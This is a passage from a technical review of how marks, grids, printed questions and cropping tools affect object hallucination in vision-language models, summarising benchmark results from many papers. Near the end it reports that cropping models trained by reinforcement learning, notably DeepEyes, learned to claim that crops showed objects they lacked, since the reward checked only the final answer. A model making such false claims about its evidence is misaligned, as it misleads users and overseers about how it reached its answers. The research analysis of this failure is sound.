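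With the cues, LLaVA's time per caption rose from 3.4 to 3.9 seconds, and Qwen2.5-VL's from 3.3 to 6.0 seconds. Models take longer to write more words, so these captions probably got longer rather than shorter. That makes the gains more convincing, although a longer caption can still cover fewer objects if much of it describes the grid. The extra time also conflicts with the researchers' statement that the method adds almost no overhead.

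POPE directly measures missed objects, and the two open models had different results on it. The last two columns are approximate percentages calculated from the published scores.

| | Accuracy | Present objects denied | Absent objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 87.3% → 89.2% | 23 → 17 | 2 → 4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 81.4% → 83.5% | 25 → 23 | 12 → 10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, adversarial | 87.4% → 83.7% | 19 → 27 | 6 → 5 |

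On the adversarial questions, the grid reduced both kinds of error for LLaVA but made Qwen2.5-VL, the better model, worse. With the grid, Qwen2.5-VL confirmed about one fewer absent object in a hundred, but it missed eight more real ones. Hasani and colleagues found that many of the missed objects lay across a grid line or filled several cells. A grid that helps a model keep its place in a long description can evidently make it harder for the model to answer a question about a single large object.

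The same cues helped with tasks that are hard mainly because it is easy to lose one's place. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 10.5 to 32.3 percent at counting, and from 49.4 to 80.6 percent at finding a particular object among many. An earlier method that used plain lines and an instruction to scan the image in order had reached 26.5 and 73.4 percent, so the labels improved accuracy beyond what the lines did.

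### Writing the question into the image

Wang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Cure or Poison?*, went beyond markers and wrote the whole question on the image. They added a white strip below the photograph, about 5 percent of its height, and printed the question there in black. They then gave the model only this image.

The researchers used 1,000 of POPE's adversarial questions. As a control, they added a blank strip to the images, which hardly changed the results. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to describe the printed question instead of answering it, so the researchers gave them a short text prompt telling them to answer the questions in the image.

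| | Qwen2.5-VL | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question as text | 80.2% | 74.4% | 84.0% |
| Question as text and in the image | 83.0% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Question in the image only | 84.3% | – | – |
| Question in the image, with the short prompt | 82.1% | 54.0% | 55.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL improved by about four points, while the other two fell to near chance. Both answered "yes" to 99 percent of the questions in the last row.

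Writing the question into the image may have recovered some of the accuracy Qwen had lost to sampling, which would make its gain less impressive. Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. In tests by Hasani and colleagues, the same model scored 87.4 percent on the full set of adversarial questions with greedy decoding and no marks.

The model also answered "yes" more often, 38 percent of the time instead of 32. If half of the questions were about absent objects, the published figures imply about 50 more correct "yes" answers and about 10 more wrong ones. Wang and colleagues argue that the model sees better, and show examples in which it says where a small or half-hidden object is. The ratio of 50 to 10 fits that view, but four selected examples can't rule out that the model simply became more likely to say "yes".

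The caption results are better evidence. On 500 COCO photographs, the share of Qwen's captions with an invented object fell from 32.3 to 24.7 percent. The baseline matches the one Hasani and colleagues got with greedy decoding, so sampling probably doesn't explain the drop this time. When the model received the request both as text and in the image, the rate was 34.2 percent, slightly above the baseline. The researchers report no figures for caption length or coverage, and they didn't test captions from the other two models.

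### Why the encoder may matter

Wang and colleagues blame the CLIP-type encoders in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP for the collapse. In CLIP's last layer, the patches containing the printed question received far more attention than the rest of the picture, on average across 35 images. The text made little difference in the early and middle layers.

Wang and colleagues also compared the vectors for a photograph with and without the printed question, though they used only one photograph. In the last twelve layers of Qwen's encoder, the two versions stayed almost identical, with a similarity above 0.95, while in CLIP they diverged. They think the difference probably comes from training, because Qwen was trained on documents and other images containing text as well as captioned pictures.

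This explanation is plausible but untested. The encoder is only one of many differences between the models, and nobody put Qwen's encoder into LLaVA to see whether the collapse disappeared. The researchers also report that all three models can read a printed question accurately, so the encoder must be passing the words on, and the fault could lie in a later step. If the strip says "Is there a backpack in the image?", the visual tokens contain information about backpacks, and a model that can't distinguish a printed word from the object it names might answer "yes" as a result. Printing a question about one object while asking about another would test this.

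### Tests on newer models

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2023 to 2025. Tests from 2026 cover newer models, but they use puzzles, counting and diagrams rather than POPE or CHAIR.

*Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison. It changed only the image, not the question, so extra instructions in the prompt can't explain the results. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, had to count shapes of a given kind or order clocks by the time they showed. Printing a number on every shape raised counting accuracy by 6 to 17.5 points, and printing numerals on the clock faces raised ordering accuracy by 8.5 to 25 points.

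The effect depended heavily on the type of mark. Averaged over the models, numbers improved counting by 11.3 points and grey shading by 1.7, while faint grid lines lowered it by 4.1. Grid lines did help every model rank shapes by size, a task where they provide a common scale. Hasani and colleagues had improved counting with lines, but they paired the lines with labels that the prompt also used.

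The models' written reasoning suggests why numbers help with counting. On unmarked images, GPT-5.4 mini mostly referred to shapes in vague terms such as "on the left side" and sometimes counted one twice. When the shapes were numbered, 86 percent of its answers referred to them by number. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often made up its own numbering on unmarked images and gained less from printed numbers. Six versions of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 235 billion parameters, all gained between 9 and 23.5 points, so even the largest benefited.

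In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent closed models. They marked a cell on the board of a puzzle game and asked for its row and column, with and without coordinate labels along the edge. The table's last column shows how each model did when it received the board as text. All figures are percentages.

| | Image | Image with labels | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
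| GPT-6.1 | 89.7 | 97.9 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6 | 88.8 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3 | 75.4 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8 | 28.7 | 24.6 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 4.2 |

With labels, a model doesn't have to count rows and columns. Most of the open models did badly without them, while the closed ones already did well enough that labels could add little. Labels didn't make up for other missing skills, though. When Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct had to follow a player through a series of moves on a labelled board, it got the final position right only 1.7 percent of the time.

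In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with puzzles that require drawing a valid path across a board. The largest model they tested, Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, solved 14.4 percent of the original puzzles and 48.4 percent when each cell had printed coordinates and words such as "star" replaced the symbols. But replacing a star with the word "star" goes beyond marking the picture, because the model no longer has to recognise the symbol. The two weakest models stayed below 1 percent whatever the researchers drew, and some simpler layouts made certain models worse at identifying the symbols.

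Labels can also have almost no effect. In *MMArch* (2026), a test on architectural figures, putting letters on the panels raised GPT-4o's score by 0.9 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.3, but lowered the other models' scores. The questions depend on specialist knowledge, which labels don't provide.

Even trivial features of a mark can affect a model's accuracy. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, asked nine models questions about marked points, such as which of two was closer to the camera. Changing only the marks' size, shape, colour or labels shifted accuracy on the same questions by up to 21 percent. When they replaced red marks with blue ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash overtook Llama 4 Scout. No style was best for every model. Woo and colleagues had found the same, and had to train a separate router for each model.

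### Where the improvement comes from

A program can draw a grid without analysing the picture, so the lines and labels contain no facts about the scene. If a model then describes the scene more accurately, the extra accuracy must come from the pixels and the existing weights. This is a good reason to think that a model which hallucinates can have the ability to do better. In the swap experiment, Qwen2.5-VL could attach a symbol to a shape and use it later without retraining.

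The argument is weaker for marks that depend on another network. SAM 2 locates objects for the model, and a segmentation network gives GPT-4V a list of regions to choose from, so some of the improvement comes from the tool.

Even with a plain grid, it isn't clear whether the marks help the encoder pick up details it had missed or help the language model use details it already had. The counting results favour the second explanation, because GPT-5.4 mini's mistakes included counting the same shape twice, which isn't a failure to detect it.

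A mark helps only if the model can make sense of it, and that seems to depend on training. *SketchVLM* (2026), a study in which models draw on images, gives a small example. A coordinate grid along the edge made GPT-5 more precise at connecting dots but didn't help Gemini 3 Pro. The paper suggests this is because Gemini is used to coordinates from 0 to 1,000 and the grid had a different scale. If that is right, whether the grid helped depended on what each model had already learned.

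Comparing finished models can't isolate the role of training here, just as it can't for the newer models' lower hallucination rates. Hasani and colleagues propose the more direct approach of including such cues in reinforcement learning.

An agent can learn to use markers selectively without being retrained. Chen, Xu and colleagues gave written rules, example images and a drawing script to an agent built on GPT-5.5, and let it decide when to mark a map. It marked the map in 57 of 100 tasks, and its average score across all 100 rose from about 76 to 80 percent. On the 43 tasks where it drew nothing, the score was the same with and without the rules.

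## Building markers into training

Hasani and colleagues suggest that future work include lines and symbols in reinforcement learning, which they hope will strengthen a model's ability to scan a picture in order. They did not test this, but they have some reason for optimism. Even without markers, Qwen2.5-VL's attention tended to start at the top left of a drawing and move down as the model described it, and the lines and symbols made this pattern sharper. Training might therefore reinforce a tendency the model already has.

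Other teams have trained models with markers or on related tasks. Their experiments provide evidence on whether such training reduces hallucination and whether the model still needs the markers afterwards.

### Numbered tags in the training data

Set-of-Mark's numbered tags helped GPT-4V but not LLaVA-1.5, and Yan, Yang and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *List Items One by One*. To use the tags, a model has to read the numbers, recognise the objects and match each number to its object. LLaVA-1.5 could read text and recognise objects, and its attention fell on the tags and the things beside them, but it failed to match them. When asked to name the tagged objects in a picture of a vase with seven tags, it listed at least eleven items, several of which repeated the vase with a different location.

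The model had almost never seen such tags. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise tagged images, ran it on two collections used to train LLaVA, and checked the 2,000 highest-scoring images from each by hand. They found 12 tagged images among 595,000 (about 0.002 percent) and 86 among 558,000 (about 0.015 percent). The true numbers may be somewhat higher, since nobody checked the other images by hand.

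They therefore created a task in which the model lists every tagged object in order. To make the examples, a segmentation network numbered the objects in COCO photographs, and GPT-4V wrote the lists. For the street photograph, the list might begin "1. a woman in a coat, 2. a bicycle, 3. a small dog". GPT-4V sometimes gave a number to a distant object that was easier to describe, so they showed it a few correct lists to imitate. They added 10,000 of these lists, along with 20,000 questions and answers about tagged images, to LLaVA's 665,000 instruction examples. Training used the ordinary next-word loss.

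The larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 had an F1 of 85.9 on POPE before this change. Afterwards it scored 87.0 on images with tags and 86.6 on images without them, so over half of the gain remained without tags. The smaller version rose from 85.9 to 86.5 on images without tags.

These gains are small enough for errors in POPE's answer key to matter, but a control experiment gives them some support. Adding 20,000 detailed captions of untagged COCO photographs, also written by GPT-4V, left the larger model's average at 85.8. The 20,000 questions and answers about tagged images raised it to 86.2, and the full set of 30,000 examples raised it to 86.6. The additional GPT-4V text therefore doesn't fully explain the gains. But the lists alone reached only 86.1, and differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance. None of the paper's seven benchmarks counts invented objects in captions.

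### Practice at locating objects

Numbered tags teach a model which words belong to which part of the image. If that is what reduces hallucination, other tasks that link words to places should help too. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, tested two that developers often include in training:

- referring expressions, where the model reads a description such as "the woman with the bicycle" and writes the coordinates of a box around her, or reads the coordinates and writes the description;
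- grounded captioning, where the model writes a caption and adds the coordinates of each object it mentions.

They trained otherwise identical models with neither task, one, or both, using three different language models. With one of these, Vicuna, they also tried a connector with a fixed set of queries. The location data had 640,000 referring examples and 150,000 captions with boxes.

Most developers train on COCO, so testing on its photographs may make hallucination look rarer than it is. The researchers therefore tested captions of 5,386 photographs from Objects365, which labels 365 kinds of object, as well as 5,000 from COCO. The table shows the share of objects mentioned in the Objects365 captions that were invented, first without location training and then with both tasks.

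| | Short captions | Long captions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 14.5% → 12.5% | 30.8% → 26.4% |
| Phi-3 | 13.0% → 12.3% | 27.2% → 27.7% |
| Vicuna | 12.4% → 12.6% | 26.1% → 26.1% |
| Vicuna, connector with queries | 15.8% → 16.7% | 31.5% → 35.1% |

Coverage changed by at most a little over one point. Geigle and colleagues conclude that location training has little to no effect on hallucination in captions, and the averages in the table support this. Llama-3's long captions improved by more than four points, but those of Vicuna with the query connector got worse by nearly as much. On short COCO captions, every model's rate changed by less than half a point.

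The models had learned to locate things. After training on both tasks, Vicuna placed its box correctly for 73.7 percent of the descriptions in a standard test, compared with 61.9 percent after training on referring expressions alone, but it invented objects as often as before.

Making the models write coordinates while captioning helped slightly. On Objects365, the share of invented objects fell by 0 to 2.4 points, but coverage also fell, by 2 to 3.7 points. The models could still give coordinates for things that weren't there. For example, one described a woman, with coordinates, in a painting that contained no woman.

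The POPE scores look like another change in how often the model answers "yes" or "no". On Objects365 photographs, training on referring expressions raised accuracy for adversarial objects and lowered it for random ones in all four set-ups. For Llama-3, on object types that COCO also labels, the adversarial score rose from 65.6 to 71.7 percent while the random score fell from 83.1 to 76.1 percent. A model that says "no" more often would produce this pattern, because it would reject more of the plausible but absent objects and also more of the objects that are present.

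### Why the two results differ

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yan and colleagues found a gain of 0.6 or 0.7 points on POPE and did not measure hallucination in captions. Geigle and colleagues found changes on POPE's adversarial COCO questions ranging from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 4.1, depending on the language model. Yan and colleagues' gain is small compared with that range.

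The tasks also train different skills, which could matter. To list tagged objects, a model has to name everything with a number, including things that most captions leave out, which is close to what it does when it describes a photograph. In a referring task, the model mostly practises turning a description into four numbers, and the description already identifies the object. Neither task includes questions about absent objects, so neither gives the model direct practice at rejecting them.

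Scale is another possible reason. Geigle and colleagues trained each model on a single consumer GPU for two to four days, updating only small add-on matrices in the language model. They acknowledge that an effect might appear with more training. Yan and colleagues used four or eight data-centre GPUs and LLaVA's full set of instructions, but far fewer location examples.

The best test of this would be to have the tag-trained LLaVA caption unfamiliar photographs and report both coverage and invented objects. So far, the evidence that training with tags reduces hallucination is a gain of less than one point on POPE.

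### A model that makes its own marks

A model can learn to produce marks itself instead of learning from marks that someone else has drawn. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SelfMark, a system that does this by adding the marks as extra visual tokens rather than drawing them on the image.

1. Locate. The model reads the image and the question and chooses a type of mark, in this case points. It then makes a prediction for every patch of the image at once. Each patch has 16 small cells, and for each cell the model estimates how many bicycles to mark there.
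2. Mark. A small network called the editor turns these estimates into one vector per patch. The editor never sees the photograph.
3. Read. The model receives the original visual tokens, the question and the new vectors, and writes its answer.

For this to work, the model has to understand the editor's vectors. During training, a program draws the correct marks in red on a blank canvas, and the model's own vision encoder processes the canvas. The editor then learns to minimise

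$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{mark}}=\frac1N\,\lVert M-Z^{*}\rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the editor's output, $Z^{*}$ is the encoder's output for the canvas and $N$ is the number of patches. The editor thus learns to produce what the encoder would have produced if someone had drawn the marks. Once training is over, the canvas is no longer necessary.

SelfMark uses points for counting, paths for planning a route across a map with holes, lines for following one curve through a tangle, and boxes for small details in large photographs. Unlike the other markers, a box makes the system crop that region from the original image and encode the crop, so it can recover details that the first set of visual tokens had lost.

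One model, based on Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, learned all four tasks. The baseline in the table is the same model trained on the same tasks without marks. V* is a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs. The counting column gives the average error, so lower is better.

| | Route planning | Line tracing | V* | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 13.9% | 80.8% | 17.9 |
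| SelfMark | 92.9% | 50.3% | 86.1% | 14.4 |
| Marks removed | 76.8% | 13.0% | 80.3% | 16.7 |
| Marks mirrored | 76.3% | 17.4% | 79.4% | 14.4 |
| Correct marks supplied | 99.1% | 99.8% | 93.9% | 6.4 |
| Trained to locate, but without marks | 72.6% | 46.0% | 79.3% | 15.0 |

When the marks were removed at answer time, the trained model fell back to about the baseline on most tasks, so it does rely on them. With correct marks, it was almost perfect at planning and tracing, but those marks show the shortest routes on a map and highlight the right curve in a tangle, so the model only has to read off the solution. The result still suggests that most of SelfMark's remaining errors on these tasks come from the locating step.

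The last row complicates the case for marks. A model that practised locating the right curve but never received any marks reached 46.0 percent on line tracing, achieving nearly nine tenths of SelfMark's gain over the baseline. The same training accounts for most of the gain in counting. It didn't help with planning or V*, where the marks or crops seem to matter. Location training can therefore improve a model considerably when the task depends on location, which makes its failure to improve captions in Geigle and colleagues' tests more informative.

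The planning result also helps distinguish lost information from unused information. For planning, SelfMark derives its marks from the same visual tokens that the model reads when it answers. The marks can't add information about the map, so they must make existing information easier to use. For counting and line tracing, the locating step uses a double-resolution version of the image, and the marks may carry some of that extra detail.

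Liu, Wang and colleagues tested visual reasoning, not hallucination in descriptions. They report no POPE or CHAIR scores, so nobody has yet shown that SelfMark makes a model invent fewer objects in its captions. The benefit may not carry over to captions automatically. A request to describe a photograph doesn't specify what to locate. Also, moving every mark to its mirror position left the counting error unchanged, so the model apparently counts the marks without checking them against the picture. If the locating step marked a bench that wasn't there, the model might well report it.

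SelfMark's advantage was smaller on a stronger model for some tasks. With Qwen3.5-9B, the baseline traced 71.8 percent of lines correctly and SelfMark traced 82.2 percent, a gain of 10 points compared with 36 on the weaker model.

### Learning when to crop

A model can also learn to select parts of an image to view more closely. In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL to write the coordinates of a region. A program then crops that region from the original image and returns it to the model, which can repeat the process several times before it answers.

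DeepEyes learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R=R_{\mathrm{acc}}+R_{\mathrm{format}}+\mathbb 1[R_{\mathrm{acc}}>0]\,R_{\mathrm{tool}}$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{acc}}$ rewards a correct answer and $R_{\mathrm{format}}$ a properly structured one. The bonus $R_{\mathrm{tool}}$ applies only if the answer is correct and the model cropped at least once. Without the bonus, the model soon stopped cropping.

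Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, call this problem a learning trap. At first the model is bad at cropping, so attempts to crop often lead to wrong answers and low rewards. Many questions don't require a crop anyway, and the model falls back on answering directly. They began with 7,500 worked examples, some of which include a wrong crop followed by a correction. During reinforcement learning, they then added a bonus of

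$$\max(H-u,\,0)$$

for an answer that uses the tool, where $u$ is the share of the model's attempts at that question that used it and $H$ is a target. The bonus disappears once the model crops often enough.

Both teams reported large gains on V*. DeepEyes raised the original model's score from 71.2 to 90.1 percent, and Pixel Reasoner reached 84 percent. But Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the DeepEyes evaluation script always listed the correct option first. When they varied the positions of the options, the original model scored 75.8 percent and DeepEyes scored 83.0, a gain of 7 points instead of 19.

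Zheng, Yang and colleagues report that DeepEyes' average score on POPE, a hallucination benchmark, rose from 85.9 to 87.7. But their scores for the original model at the three difficulty levels average 86.5, which would make the gain about one point. The score rose from 87.2 to 91.8 on random objects but fell from 85.9 to 84.0 on adversarial ones. This is the opposite of the pattern that Geigle and colleagues found, and it suggests that DeepEyes answers "yes" more often, both for objects that are in the image and for plausible ones that aren't.

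### Cropping without looking

Later studies found that these models often don't use what the crop shows. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from training to improvement in the model's own ability rather than to the tool, and finds that the training mainly made the tool less harmful.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*. They replaced a model's first crop on V* with either a crop that contained the object in question or a random one that didn't, then checked what the model wrote about the replacement. CodeV is a similar model whose developers rewarded it for cropping the right region, and FaithTWI is the researchers' own model.

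| | Reported the object when the crop lacked it | Missed the object when the crop showed it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes answered that the object was present almost regardless of what the crop showed, and CodeV usually answered that it was absent. Although all three older models cropped on more than 94 percent of questions, access to the tool raised their accuracy by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowered it.

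When the researchers repeated DeepEyes' training, they found that it improved the model's accuracy but also taught it a new kind of hallucination. Accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, while the share of irrelevant crops in which the model reported the object rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. The model was getting better at answering from the whole image, and the reward did not penalise false statements about the crop as long as the final answer was right.

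Training with crops may still have improved the model's performance without them. Zheng, Yang and colleagues trained a version on the same data without crops, and it scored 60.8 percent on a set of very large images, compared with 72.6 percent for DeepEyes. Yet Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the cropping tool from DeepEyes lowered its score on that benchmark by only 1.4 points. Most of the advantage seems to have remained without crops, much as some of the gain from numbered tags did without the tags, although the two teams' tests may not be fully comparable.

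FaithTWI learns from questions where looking closer makes a difference. During training, the researchers repeatedly measure how often the current model answers a question correctly from the whole image, and how often it does so when it also receives the right crop. They keep the question only if

$$a_{\text{with crop}}-a_{\text{whole image}}\ge\delta$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $\delta$ is a minimum improvement. As the model gets better, questions that no longer need a crop drop out. A further reward encourages it to answer directly when it can do so reliably. About 7.5 percent of the 13,000 training questions are unanswerable, because the researchers hid the relevant part of the image.

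Cropping now helps FaithTWI, which scored 77.3 percent on the very large images with crops and 71.5 percent without. It also scored highest among the cropping models on HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark that includes questions with false premises, with 70.7 percent against 54.4 for Pixel Reasoner and 47.5 for DeepEyes. On RePOPE, the version of POPE with corrected labels, it only tied with Pixel Reasoner at 93.6 percent. When FaithTWI chose its own crops, it still reported the object in 18.2 percent of the crops that missed it.

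Practice at admitting that evidence is missing appears to contribute much more to FaithTWI's improvement on HaloQuest than practice at cropping. Without the unanswerable questions in its training data, FaithTWI's score fell 39 points to 31.7 percent, compared with a drop of only 9 points without both the selection of questions and the reward for direct answers. The comparison also leaves out the original Qwen2.5-VL, so it's unclear whether learning to crop reduced hallucination or FaithTWI just avoided the damage seen in earlier cropping models.

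### What each route requires

The table compares the three approaches. The times are from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who ran the models on V* with one GPU. Their baseline took 0.5 seconds per question.

| | What the model learns | What it needs when answering | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with tags, then drop them | To match numbers, objects and words | Nothing extra | 30,000 examples written by GPT-4V, plus ordinary instruction tuning |
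| Make its own marks (SelfMark) | To locate what a question is about and to read the marks | An editor network and extra steps, 1.1 seconds in total | Labels for locations, and 27 hours on 16 GPUs |
| Call a cropping tool (DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner) | To choose a region and request it | A cropping program and several rounds, 3.8 to 4.9 seconds | For DeepEyes, reinforcement learning on about 330,000 sampled answers |

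Training with tags is the most convenient option for users because the finished model runs like any other. Yan and colleagues measured a further gain of a few tenths of a point when tags were also used at inference, but this requires a segmentation network to draw them. The model still can't recover a detail that its visual tokens have lost without a crop or a sharper encoder.

Tools can recover such details, and they are easy to extend. Zheng, Yang and colleagues gave DeepEyes a tool for rotating images by describing it in the prompt, and accuracy on rotated text rose from 80.1 to 83.6 percent. Other systems write code that draws lines or boxes on the image, then take the marked image as input. As with MARINE, though, a tool's mistakes can end up in the answer. In an example from Liu, Wang and colleagues, a detector marks only 9 of 36 objects, so the model miscounts them.

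SelfMark uses no outside tools and is several times faster than the cropping models, but it needs labels that show where the marks belong. A program can generate these for mazes and tangled lines, while people usually have to add them for ordinary photographs.

None of these experiments tests Hasani and colleagues' proposal to use reinforcement learning with lines and symbols on the image. The history of DeepEyes suggests that if the model can earn the reward without using the grid, it may learn to mention the symbols without relying on them. A possible remedy, based on FaithTWI's selection rule, is to train on pictures where the grid improves the current model's answers. For captions, the reward would also have to count the real objects the model leaves out.
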